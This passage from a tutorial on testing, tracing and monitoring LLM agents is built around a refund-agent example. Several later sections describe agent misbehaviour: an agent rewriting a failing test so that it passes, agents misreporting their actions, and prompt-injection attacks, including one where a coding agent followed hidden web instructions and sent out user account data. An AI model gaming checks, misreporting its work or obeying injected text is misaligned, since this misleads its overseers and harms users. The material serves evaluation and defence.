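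These are the SPRT's scores before taking logarithms. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, prove that a test of this kind matches the SPRT exactly when the bet size is ideal. In their experiments, its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for every permitted bet. A badly chosen bet can still greatly reduce the test's power. If the engineer bets as though the pass rate had fallen to 50%, each failure multiplies the money by 5 and each pass by 0.56. Against an agent whose true rate is 80%, the money tends to shrink, and the test would miss most such regressions.

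The bet also doesn't require independent runs, as long as the chance of failure on each run stays within the limit whatever happened before. The other calculations do, and the refund agent's memory makes its runs dependent, so the shop should restore the notes, the order database and the payment records before each run. Bhardwaj also warns about vendors that reuse stored responses to identical requests or update the model in the middle of a test. Nobody can reset everything in live use, so Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends treating interactions as a dependent sequence.

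### At least one success, or success every time

Papers on agents report two success rates over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with pass rate p and independent attempts, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. If the refund agent succeeds on 90% of runs, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight.

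The at-least-once rate is useful when something can pick out a good attempt and discard the rest without harm. A coding agent can write five patches and keep one that passes the project's tests. The refund agent can't take back a payment to the wrong customer, so the shop needs the every-time rate, which indicates how often eight customers with the same complaint would all get acceptable service.

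An agent may solve many more tasks at least once in several attempts than it solves every time. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, run in the R2E-Gym harness, solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance of being solved on each attempt, these figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks reliably and failed others almost every time.

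A team has to calculate the chance of several straight successes for each task and then average the results. If an agent passes one task 100% of the time and another 80% of the time, its average chance of eight straight successes is 58%. Raising its average pass rate of 90% to the eighth power would wrongly give 43%. Small samples create a further bias. If 18 of 20 runs pass, raising 0.9 to the fifth power gives an estimated 59% chance of five straight successes. The standard unbiased method calculates the share of all possible groups of five among the 20 runs that contain only successes, which is 55%.

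Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how the choice of pass rate can change a conclusion. They compared a model before and after further training on simulated business tasks. Its single-attempt pass rate rose in all five areas, for example from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support. But the two versions did not differ significantly in the overall share of tasks they solved at least once in five attempts. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

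Engineers who multiply failure rates, as these formulas do, can also overestimate how much a second agent protects against failure. If two agents each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether failures were independent on 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. Their failures were less strongly linked when the second agent used a different model.

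### Repeated runs are not new tasks

The shop's customers will bring complaints that are not in its suite. Running the same 20 tests hundreds of times gives a very precise pass rate for those 20, but only limited information about other complaints. Milletarì and Kundu express this with two sources of variance. For M tasks with N runs each,

variance of the average pass rate = (τ² + w/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much true pass rates differ between tasks, and w is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single run on a task. More runs reduce only the second term.

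Suppose the refund agent always passes ten of its 20 tests and passes each of the other ten 80% of the time. The variance in pass rate between tests, τ², is then 0.01, and the average variance between runs of the same test, w, is 0.08. With ten runs per test, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is 3.0 percentage points. An engineer who treats the 200 runs as 200 separate tasks would calculate 2.1 points. Unlimited runs of the same 20 tests would only reduce the standard error to 2.2 points, whereas running 200 different tests once each would reduce it to 2.1. The gap between the correct and incorrect calculations can be much larger when pass rates vary more between tasks. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks, 20 runs each and pass rates spread between 0 and 100%, the correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as separate tasks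 gave 2.5.

Similar tasks cause the same problem. If ten of the shop's tests are about broken kettles, a change in how the agent handles kettles can affect all ten. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of when agents should act or hold back, deals with this by resampling whole families of related tasks to calculate confidence intervals.

When a team compares two versions on the same suite, much of the variation between tasks cancels out, because a task that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. In the banking area of Milletarì and Kundu's tests, the two versions' pass rates had standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points, but the difference between them had a standard error of 1.2 points.

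When a fixed suite is rerun, pooling can even overstate the noise. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each. It solved 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other. It never solved 83 tasks and always solved 10, so only 35 had mixed results. The standard deviation from rerunning the suite was about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.75 from the pooled formula. The 83 unsolved tasks also can't reveal a regression, since the agent has no successes on them to lose. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) reports separate standard errors for reruns and for variation across tasks, so readers can use the one that fits their question.

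An average can improve even when results on some tasks get worse. The trained model gained 14.5 points on banking tasks, but its observed pass rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those drops were probably due to chance, since only 46 of the changes in either direction were individually significant. The shop would want to rerun those 28 tasks before deciding whether to release.

### Comparing behaviour as well as results

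Since a pass or fail discards almost everything in a trace, Bhardwaj proposes to get more out of each run. AgentAssay turns every trace into a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers. They include how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it met and recovered from errors, and what the run cost. It then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions with Hotelling's T² test:

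T² = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × dᵀS⁻¹d

In this formula, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, d is the list of differences between the two averages, and S describes how the features normally vary together. One extra tool call produces a large T² if the refund agent has always made two calls, and a small one if it usually makes from one to ten. Before the test, the framework compresses the features into the few combinations that account for 95% of their variation. In preliminary experiments, three to eight combinations were enough.

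AgentAssay also adapts the number of runs to the agent. It makes about ten calibration runs, measures how much their fingerprints vary, and calculates how many runs the comparison needs. For a very stable agent, the basic formula gives five runs, but a minimum and a safety margin raise this to between 15 and 25.

Stored traces can save more money. If the shop has kept last month's traces, it can use them to check which tools the agent used and whether any refund broke a rule, with no new model calls. Traces of the old version can also serve as a baseline, so only the new version needs fresh runs.

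AgentAssay can also run most tests on a cheaper model whose behaviour correlates with the main model's, or start the SPRT from the results of earlier tests. Reusing earlier results is risky if they came from a version that behaved differently. In Bhardwaj's extreme case, starting from 20 misleading old runs raises the limit on the false-alarm rate from 5% to 37%.

### Changing the agent or its input on purpose

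A team can find out whether its suite would notice a regression by causing one. AgentAssay extends mutation testing from code to the agent's other parts:

| Part | Examples of mutations |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Replace a word with a synonym, reorder or delete instructions, add irrelevant text |
| Tools | Remove a tool, reorder the list, put misleading text in a description |
| Model | Switch to a similar model or an older version |
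| Context | Cut the input short, add irrelevant documents, reorder them |

Suppose the shop deletes the instruction to get approval for refunds above $200. If every test in the suite involves a cheaper item, the mutant will pass as often as the original, and the shop will have found a gap in its tests. (The harness should still block the payment, but the agent may promise the customer a refund that never comes.)

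Since an agent may fail by chance, one failed run isn't enough to kill a mutant. Bhardwaj counts a mutant as killed if the test's verdict changes, if its pass rate differs significantly and by a meaningful amount, or if the distribution of outputs or traces differs significantly. The last condition makes the score harder to interpret. A synonym in the prompt might lead to slightly longer replies that are just as good, so killing this mutant doesn't show that the suite can detect harmful changes.

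Mutation testing also requires many runs of every mutant on every task. Twelve mutants, 50 tasks and 50 runs each would take 30,000 runs. Using only the most informative 30% of mutations, and halving the runs with the SPRT, would cut that total by 85%. Bhardwaj also derives a formula for the probability that a suite with a high mutation score catches a real regression, assuming that complex faults resemble combinations of simple ones. That assumption has support for ordinary code, but nobody has tested it at scale for agents.

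Metamorphic testing changes the input and checks how the answer changes. It is useful when nobody can say exactly what the right answer is, but someone can say how the answers to two related inputs should compare. For example, reordering the list of tools or adding a spelling mistake to the complaint shouldn't affect whether the refund agent pays for a broken kettle. Raising the price from $180 to $250, past the approval limit, should make the agent ask for approval.

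Chance also affects these comparisons. If the agent refunds immediately in 90% of runs and otherwise asks for a photograph, two runs on the same message will disagree 18% of the time. A single disagreement between two wordings is therefore weak evidence that the wording matters. The shop has to compare how often the agent refunds under each wording, or follow AgentAssay and check whether disagreements have become more frequent since the last version. Either method needs about as many runs as other comparisons of rates. AgentAssay lists metamorphic tests among those that need only stored traces, which holds only if the traces already include runs of both wordings.

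Huo and colleagues consider metamorphic testing promising, along with property-based testing, which checks a general rule on many generated inputs. They cite early programs for testing agents, such as ToolFuzz, which feeds unusual inputs to tools, and ChainFuzzer, which tests workflows that use several tools. They note that no comprehensive framework yet handles variation from the prompt, model, tools, memory and environment together.

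### What AgentAssay's experiments found

Bhardwaj evaluated AgentAssay with five models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code), using 7,605 runs that cost $227 in total. Bhardwaj used most of the runs to measure how much the agents varied. Another experiment compared five ways of checking for a regression on ten combinations of model and scenario, with 25 repetitions each.

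| Method | New runs per check | Average cost | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs, pass/fail | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| SPRT, pass/fail | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| SPRT with fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| The same with an adaptive budget | 20.3 | $0.058 | 86% |
| Full system with stored traces | 0 | $0 | 94% |

The SPRT used 78% fewer runs than the fixed test under unusually favourable conditions. Every agent passed every run, so the SPRT always stopped after the same number of runs. For an agent that passes 90% of the time, the saving would be closer to half.

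Pass/fail testing had a 0% detection rate because pass rates never fell, so it was correct to report no regression. Bhardwaj describes the 86% detection rate as sensitivity to changes in behaviour, such as different response lengths, and says that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation. Until those are done, nobody can tell how many of the detections were false alarms. A fairer trial would compare a version with itself to count the false alarms, and then with a deliberately damaged copy.

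The free checks in the last row can't replace tests of a new version, because a version that has never run has no traces. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and requires new runs of any candidate version. The tasks were also small. Average output ranged from 106 to 561 tokens per run, depending on the model, and no model cost more than half a cent per run on average. Bhardwaj cites agents that cost $5 to $15 per run as a reason for the method, but did not test agents that take hundreds of steps.

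A fingerprint can change without the agent getting worse. If the shop asks for shorter replies, the fingerprint will change even if every refund is still correct. A fingerprint may also look normal when the agent makes a mistake, because an agent that refunds order 4471 instead of 4417 uses the same tools, takes the same number of steps and costs the same. The shop may still be able to use fingerprints to find tasks on which behaviour has shifted, and spend more of its testing budget on pass/fail runs of those tasks.

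## Specifying correct behaviour and checking runs against it

An oracle for the refund agent has to accept many runs. The agent can ask for a photograph before or after it looks up the order, and it can word its reply in many ways. Deciding which runs are acceptable is difficult, and testers call this the oracle problem. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes a way to specify business agents, therefore defines success as a class of outcomes, any of which counts as a pass. The class can include a justified refusal to decide or a handover to a person.

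An oracle can also be too lenient, because a run can break a rule and still reach the correct result. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) examined 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. The benchmark scores only the final state of the database, and by that measure Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, succeeded in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. The figure fell to 0% when every attempt also had to follow the 37 policy rules that could be checked automatically. Much of the drop came from a minor offence, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which occurred in 97% to 99% of the model's successful runs. But a check of the final database could also have missed a serious violation.

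### Four oracles for one refund

Suppose a customer returns a faulty $250 espresso machine. The shop's approval rule appears only in the agent's prompt, and the harness doesn't check it. The agent looks up the order, refunds the $250 and only then asks a supervisor, who approves. The agent then tells the customer that the money will arrive today, although the payment system gave a date five days away.

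| Oracle | What it examines | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the final state | Whether the ledger shows one $250 refund and the order has an approval | Pass |
| Rule over the trace | Whether the approval came before the payment | Fail, because of the order of the steps |
| Human label | The whole trace and the shop's policy | Fail for both mistakes, if the reviewer reads closely |
| Judge | The same material, read by a language model | Fail for one mistake or both, or a pass if the model overlooks them |

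The first two oracles cost little to run and give the same verdict every time. Checking only the final state leaves the agent free to choose its route, which is usually what the shop wants. A rule over the trace should therefore restrict only the steps that matter. If it required the exact sequence of tool calls in a reference answer, it would reject many good runs. Neither oracle would detect the false promise about the money unless someone had written a check for it. The shop could require a run to pass both automatic checks, then send only the reply to a judge and have people review a sample of the judge's verdicts.

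### Preparing the test

A verdict also depends on how the tester sets up the run. If order 4417 is missing from the test database, the agent can't refund it, and the tester caused the failure. *SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests agents through their screens and avoids this problem by specifying the setup, the prompt and the expected behaviour together. In one example, an agent should answer an email from David with the company's third-quarter projections. One language model drafts the test, and a second checks the draft and adds the missing projections to the setup. Another model then creates the data and adjusts the specification if the environment can't support it, for example because the test system can send an email to the inbox but can't change its date.

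The reviewing model also checks that the oracle accepts every valid way of doing the task. An agent may find David's email by searching or by scrolling, and a test that accepts only one of these would wrongly fail an agent that used the other. After the run, one model inspects what changed in the mailbox and another decides whether there was a bug. In this example, the agent sent the projections but signed the email "[your name]", which counted as a bug.

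Ahmed and colleagues ran 99 tests on five agents for email, file management and personnel questions. SpecOps found 164 bugs that human annotators accepted, at an average cost of $0.73 per test. Test scripts written by a language model found 13, and AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, found none. AutoGPT delivered the test prompt in only 11% of tests. When asked to test another agent's backup feature, it tried to make the backup itself. The researchers also simulated 20 setup failures, such as a lost internet connection, and SpecOps abandoned each test without attributing the failure to the agent.

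A test can also include the rules that the agent must respect. ST-WebAgentBench attaches 3,057 policy rules to 375 tasks in three web applications. Company rules override a user's preferences, which override the instructions for a task. If the company requires private code repositories, for example, the agent must keep a new one private even when the user asks for a public one. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, give credit only for tasks that the agent completes without breaking any rule:

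completion under policy = (number of tasks completed with no violations) / (number of tasks)

The three agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% under policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% with one rule in force to 7.1% with more than five, although the plain completion rate hardly changed. All three agents used GPT-4o, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. A small gap between the two rates can also reflect weak performance rather than compliance. WebVoyager, the weakest agent, had the smallest gap because it seldom got far enough for the rules to apply.

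These rates count a task as successful if any of three attempts succeeds. Under a stricter criterion that requires success in all three runs, the agents scored 2% to 5%. Levy and colleagues say this criterion also requires compliance in every run, but their formula counts only completion, so an agent could satisfy it while breaking a rule every time. Their check for user consent compares the agent's question with a required message by text similarity, so it could penalise a sensible request that is worded differently.

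### Calibrating a judge

Teams calibrate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Two common measures are precision, the share of the judge's reports that people confirm, and recall, the share of real problems that the judge reports. SpecOps's judge had a precision of 92% (164 of 179 reported bugs) and a recall of 86% (164 of 190 real bugs). The annotators classified bugs that SpecOps had already reported, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

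Judges can do worse on other tasks, and people also make mistakes. Xiao and colleagues cite results on R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 agent records that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o scored 74.4% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while human reviewers scored about 89%. A team that calibrates a judge against one reviewer's labels may therefore copy that reviewer's errors.

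A judge can be consistently too strict or too lenient. In another of Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a second language model checked each action that a customer-service agent proposed. With this guard, the system correctly blocked 98% of forbidden tasks but completed only 24% of permitted ones, compared with 91% without the guard. A judge may also accept an agent's claims too readily. Ahmed and colleagues found that test scripts written by a language model often relied on the agent's own account of what it had done. Because agents often misreport their actions, SpecOps gathers independent evidence from the environment. Finally, a judge may give different verdicts when it evaluates the same trace more than once.

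Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) at Meta calibrated the LLM judges for Wink, a monitor for coding agents. They compared several models' judgements with human labels for each kind of misbehaviour and required a precision of at least 80%. They put examples from real users' complaints in the prompt and chose Claude Sonnet 4, which performed best.

If a judge's errors are stable, the shop can correct for them. Suppose the judge passes a share a of acceptable runs and a share b of unacceptable ones. If the true pass rate is p, the judge's pass rate q will be

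q = a × p + b × (1 − p), so p = (q − b) / (a − b)

If a judge passes 95% of correct runs and 20% of incorrect ones, an observed pass rate of 88% implies a true pass rate of about 91%. The judge's errors also shrink the measured differences between versions. A fall in the true pass rate from 90% to 80% will appear as a fall from 87.5% to 80%, and detecting it takes about 410 runs per version instead of 214.

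The correction is only as reliable as the estimates of a and b. If the shop labels 200 ordinary runs and 90% are acceptable, only 20 will be unacceptable. If the judge passes four of those, b could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. The shop should therefore seek out unacceptable runs to label. It should also label new runs and re-estimate a and b when the judge's model changes or the agent starts to make new kinds of mistakes.

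### Behavioural contracts and temporal rules

A behavioural contract states what an agent must do, under what conditions, and how to check it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* divides a contract into five parts: the context and preconditions, the request, the acceptable outcomes, the procedure for reaching a verdict, and the limits on what the agent may do. For the refund agent, a precondition might be that the order exists, and the $200 rule would be a limit. Limits can have their own version number, so the shop can change the amount without rewriting every contract.

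Bhardwaj's earlier Agent Behavioral Contracts have four parts: preconditions, invariants (conditions that must always hold), governance rules and recovery. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) accepts the first three but objects to automatic recovery when it means relaxing a threshold after a violation. If the refund limit rose after a series of blocked requests, a fraudster could keep asking until it was high enough. A supervisor can later approve a refund that was wrongly blocked, but the shop may not get back money it has already paid out. The paper concludes that only people should relax such limits.

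Some rules depend on the order of events, and temporal logic can state them exactly. Let "big" mean that the agent requests a refund above $200, and "approved" that a supervisor has approved it. The shop's rule is

(not big) W approved

The W stands for "weak until". No big refund may occur until an approval does, and if no approval ever occurs, no big refund may occur at all. In their refund example, Xiao and colleagues use a stronger "until", which also requires an approval to occur eventually. If the shop used that version, a conversation with a single $180 refund would fail because it had no approval, even though it didn't need one.

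Software can turn the formula into a small machine with three states: waiting, approved and violated. It starts in the waiting state. An approval moves it to "approved", where it stays, and a big refund moves it from "waiting" to "violated". Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, uses this machine during a live run to check each tool call before it takes effect and block any that would break the rule. After a run, it can replay the trace through the same machine to check whether the run broke the rule, without using a language model.

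A formal rule can be precise and still not match what the shop meant, and this formula has two gaps. One approval permits any number of big refunds later in the conversation, and two refunds of $150 would still avoid approval, as with the two kettles. The shop can close both gaps by applying the rule to the running total for each order and requiring the approval to cover that total.

ContrAgent can also separate an agent's failures from those of its environment. For example, a contract can include the assumption that the approval service returns valid records. If the service breaks, the contract no longer applies and the failure doesn't count against the agent. Rules that require a future action are harder to enforce. A live check can stop a refund that lacks approval, but it can't treat a missing confirmation email as a violation while there is still time to send one. ContrAgent reminds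 the agent to send the email before the conversation closes and records a failure if the agent never does.

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which covers procedures in seven areas such as banking and healthcare. With contracts, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 90% of permitted tasks and correctly blocked 98% of forbidden ones. When the researchers instead put the procedures in the prompt, it completed 64% and blocked 94%. A weaker model blocked only 45% with the same prompt, but 98% with contracts. The test conditions favoured contracts because the benchmark already supplied the procedures as structured rules. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers also work.

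### Checking a protocol before agents use it

A contract can govern one agent's actions, but several agents can block one another even if each behaves reasonably. Suppose the shop adds a stock agent alongside the refund agent. To process a return, each must lock both the order record and the stock record so that nobody else can change them. If the refund agent locks the order record while the stock agent locks the stock record, each will wait for the other forever, which is called a deadlock. It only happens with unlucky timing, so it might not appear even in hundreds of tests.

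A model checker looks for such cases by exploring every state that a simplified description of the system can reach. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents with TLA+, a formal language that describes a system as states and the transitions between them. A language model turns a task description into a coordination protocol, which lists the agents, the locks, the permitted messages and each agent's steps. The checker then tries every order of events and every choice that the protocol allows. If it finds a deadlock, it returns a counterexample, the exact sequence of steps that leads to the deadlock. The language model uses this to repair the protocol, and the checker runs again. In the shop's case, the repair might be to make both agents always lock the order record first.

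Of 48 tasks, 30 passed at the first attempt, and the rest needed one to four repairs. The checker finished within a minute on every task, even when a protocol had 7.7 million states. Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repairs. In a typical deadlock, a coordinating agent stopped after receiving the expected number of messages. Another agent, whose tool call had failed, then sent an extra message that no agent would read.

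Within its bounds, the check proves that the protocol can't deadlock, that two agents never hold the same lock, and that no lock or unread message remains at the end. The main bound is the number of messages waiting in each channel, which is three by default, and the checker reports a violation if the protocol could exceed it. The proof doesn't cover a larger number of agents, and it doesn't show that the agents will ever finish or that they refund the right customer. When the checker ran out of time on difficult tasks, some repairs simplified the rules for retrying. The proof then applies to the simplified protocol, which may omit behaviour the task needed.

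The agents must also follow the protocol that the checker approved. TraceFix puts each agent's steps in its prompt, and a monitor rejects any message or lock that isn't in the design. The monitor doesn't enforce the order of steps, so an agent can still take two permitted locks in the wrong order. Xia and colleagues compared four ways of running the agents on simulated versions of the tasks. They used GPT-5 mini and ran each way 432 times.

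| How the agents coordinate | Runs that met every objective | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Checked protocol in the prompt, with a monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Checked protocol in the prompt only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A program handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Group chat without a protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

A program that controls all coordination prevented the most deadlocks, but it couldn't adapt when another tool failed, so many runs left objectives unfinished. To measure how much model checking itself helped, the researchers ran 15 tasks under the same monitor, with protocols that had passed the check and with versions that had not. With the protocols that had passed, 14.1% of runs got stuck, compared with 31.1% for the others. Xia and colleagues suggest that a monitor could catch many of the remaining deadlocks by also tracking each agent's current step.

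### Rules learned from earlier runs

Some rules can be learned from earlier runs instead of written by hand. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes detectors that learn what counts as abnormal in this way. One method is to collect normal traces and look for patterns that hold in all of them. For a coding agent, this might produce the invariant "never edit a file before reading it"; for the refund agent, "never refund an order before looking it up". *TraceAegis* (2025) builds a profile of an agent from its tools' inputs and outputs and the order of the calls. A company can record these at its network gateway, even if it can't see the agent's prompt, its reasoning or the model's internal activations.

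A pattern that always holds in the record may still be a coincidence. Even after 3,000 normal runs without an exception, legitimate exceptions could still occur in about 1 run in 1,000. The recorded runs may also share a fault. If the agent has always refunded kettles without checking for damage, the first run in which it asks for a photograph will look abnormal. Someone who knows the shop's policy should therefore decide which patterns become rules and which only prompt a closer look when broken.

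*AgentGuard* (2026) learns from bad runs instead. A reviewer marks the abnormal action in each trace, and the system records the action's context, its outcome and the evidence. In one example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, but the agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes. What the system learns from such a run is easier to interpret than a pattern from normal runs, but it needs an example of a failure before it can guard against that kind of failure.

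### Correcting a run in progress

A monitor can respond to a suspicious pattern by advising the agent, which does less harm than blocking it if the monitor is wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* on agents that fix reported software bugs. Their monitor turns the trace into a graph whose nodes are the agent's actions, so repeated actions appear as loops. It checks for loops, departures from the intended plan (such as submitting a fix without testing it), and long periods without progress. When it finds a loop or a departure from the plan, it removes the latest step from the agent's history and inserts a message explaining the problem. When the agent stops making progress, the monitor only adds advice, because it is unclear which step caused the problem.

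The researchers started with 153 tasks on which agents had shown such problems. They reran each task three times without the monitor and kept the 86 on which the problems recurred in at least two runs. With the monitor, the share of runs with loops fell from 100% to 0–8.9%, depending on the model. Departures from the plan fell less, from 37–74% to 9–18%. Liu and colleagues suspect that an agent readily accepts that it is looping, but may skip a test despite the reminder if it judges its fix correct.

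The share of bugs that the agents fixed rose by 6.9 to 23.5 percentage points, depending on the model. In absolute terms, this was an increase from about nine tasks to 19. The comparison favours the monitor, because a task counted as solved without it only if the agent succeeded in every run that showed the problem. The researchers also chose tasks on which the agents had looped, so some improvement in a new run was likely even without the monitor. They did not test it on tasks where the agents were doing well and a false warning could do harm. In the researchers' wider analysis of 4,000 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 solved more tasks than weaker models but showed more of certain inefficient search patterns, so a run can include such patterns and still solve the task.

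At Meta, Wink checks a coding agent's trace every few steps while the agent continues to work. It uses a language model to look for loops, repeated tool failures and departures from the user's instructions, and inserts advice when it finds one. Nanda and colleagues estimated that 29% of runs contained at least one such problem. They then split live traffic in half for 15 days and turned Wink on for one half.

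| Measure | Change with Wink |
|---|---|
| Failed tool calls | Down 4.2% (from 5.29% of calls to 5.07%) |
| Tokens per session | Down 5.3% |
| Interventions by engineers per session | Down 4.2% |
| Running time per session | Down 4.3%, not statistically significant |

These effects are much smaller than Wink's recovery rate suggests. A judge found that agents recovered in 91% of runs with one piece of advice and 79% of runs with several. But recovery meant only that the same problem didn't return and the agent made progress over the next 15 steps. Some agents would have recovered anyway, and Nanda and colleagues saw cases where the agent had recovered before the advice arrived. People checked a few dozen runs and found that the judge's precision was about 86%. If that precision holds for all the runs, people would confirm a recovery in about 78% of those with one piece of advice, plus any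 that the judge missed.

In a separate experiment, Wink's detector found problems in 15.1% of checks when the agent received advice and in 18.6% when it did not. The reported p-value is very small, but its calculation assumes that the 8,032 checks were independent, although they came from 1,470 runs. None of these measurements shows whether the agents wrote better code. Engineers may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, or because they failed to notice its mistakes.

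### Goals that resist formal rules

Formal methods are hard to apply to a goal like good customer service because nobody can write a formula for it. Mirto and colleagues, who make the same point about vague goals, recommend stating the limits of the agent's autonomy precisely, enforcing those limits while it runs, and testing the rest through realistic scenarios. Limits can be stated and enforced this way because they often concern things that software can record, such as an amount, a permission or the order of two tool calls. For example, the shop can require approval for a $250 refund without defining helpfulness.

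Many, but not all, of the worst mistakes involve such actions. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on 22 models, in which text hidden in an email or web page was meant to redirect an agent. Contracts that blocked suspicious recipients and other targets reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, although the researchers used the benchmark's own answers to decide which targets were legitimate. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call. It might have abandoned its task or written something harmful in its reply, and a check on tool calls can't prevent either.

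People can also make mistakes when they turn a policy into rules. ContrAgent uses a language model to draft a formula from each sentence, then translates the formula back into English for a person to review. That review might catch the wrong kind of "until", but even a correct formula can't check some requirements about the content of a message. The $200 rule can ensure that a supervisor approves the refund, but not that the agent described the complaint accurately when it asked for approval. A person or a calibrated judge has to read the request to check that.

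## Tracing, replaying and locating failures

A customer reports a broken kettle from order 4417, and the refund agent replies that the shop can't refund it. The model had looked up the wrong order, 4471, which was for an espresso machine. The last failure in the trace is a supervisor's refusal several steps later, so a developer might start by investigating the approval process. An oracle can establish that the run failed, but to repair the agent, the developer also has to find the step where it went wrong.

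### What a trace records

Tracing software stores a run as a tree of spans. A span is a timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. It carries its own identifier and that of its parent, the operation that started it, so software can rebuild the tree even if the operations ran on different machines. This is a simplified trace of a run in which the shop paid for a $180 kettle twice:

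```
invoke_agent refund_agent      7.9 s
  chat model                   1.4 s   requests lookup of order 4417
  execute_tool lookup_order    0.2 s   one kettle, $180
  chat model                   1.6 s   requests refund of $180
  execute_tool issue_refund    3.3 s   "refund complete"
    POST /payments             3.0 s   timed out
    POST /payments             0.3 s   paid $180
  chat model                   1.4 s   writes to the customer
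```

The model called `issue_refund` once. The two payment requests under that call show that the tool retried after a timeout, and the shop's ledger confirms that both payments went through. The developer should fix the retry code, not the prompt. The model's messages alone would not have revealed the duplicate payment, because the tool only reported "refund complete".

A model span should contain the exact input, the output, the model's name and settings, and the number of tokens. A tool span should contain the arguments, the result and any error. If the trace omits the model's input, a developer can't tell whether the model failed to use a detail, such as an order number, or never received it.

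Anthropic's Research system missed information that was easy to find. Poor queries, a poor choice of sources and failing tools could all produce the same incomplete answer, but they look different in a trace of the intermediate steps. A poor query appears in the arguments of a search call. The choice of source was poor if the search returned a good page and the agent opened a worse one. A failing tool leaves an error or an empty result. According to Ge and colleagues' retelling of Anthropic's June 2025 account, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the team located the failures and addressed their causes after adding tracing to the live system.

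Tracing tools can exchange spans only if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises such records for all kinds of software, is developing names for generative AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend naming a model call after the operation and the model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover agents. The conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's vendor from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.40 added a span for retrieval, and version 1.41 required each tool span to include the tool's name.

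Existing tracing libraries keep the old names by default, so two libraries in one agent may label the same thing differently. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) reports that on August 21 the conventions still had the status "Development" and no official release. A team that keeps traces for a year should therefore store the conventions' version with each trace, because a search for one field name may miss traces that use a different one.

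### Activity outside the harness

A harness records only the operations that its developers chose to trace. When an agent runs a shell command, the command may start other programs that read files and open network connections, but the trace may show only the command and its output. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records this activity from the operating system instead, using eBPF, a feature that lets small, safety-checked programs run inside the Linux kernel.

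AgentSight uses one probe to read the agent's exchanges with the model inside the encryption library, where the text is unencrypted, and another to record new processes, opened files and network connections. To join the two records, it tracks the processes the agent started and their descendants. It also looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and for file names, addresses or commands that appear in both records. A second language model then reads the joined record and reports anything suspicious.

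In one test, a coding agent had to build a program whose README file led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack. Across three tasks, AgentSight slowed the agent by 0.4% to 4.9%. Its evaluation includes three case studies but no count of missed attacks or false alarms. The refund agent needs such a system less because it has no shell and all its actions pass through the harness.

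### The earliest decisive error

The failed run from the start of this section went as follows:

1. The customer reports a broken kettle from order 4417.
2. The model requests a lookup of order 4471.
3. The tool returns an espresso machine for $250.
4. The model requests a refund of $250.
5. The harness asks a supervisor for approval.
6. The supervisor finds no complaint about an espresso machine and refuses.
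7. The model tells the customer that the shop can't refund the kettle.

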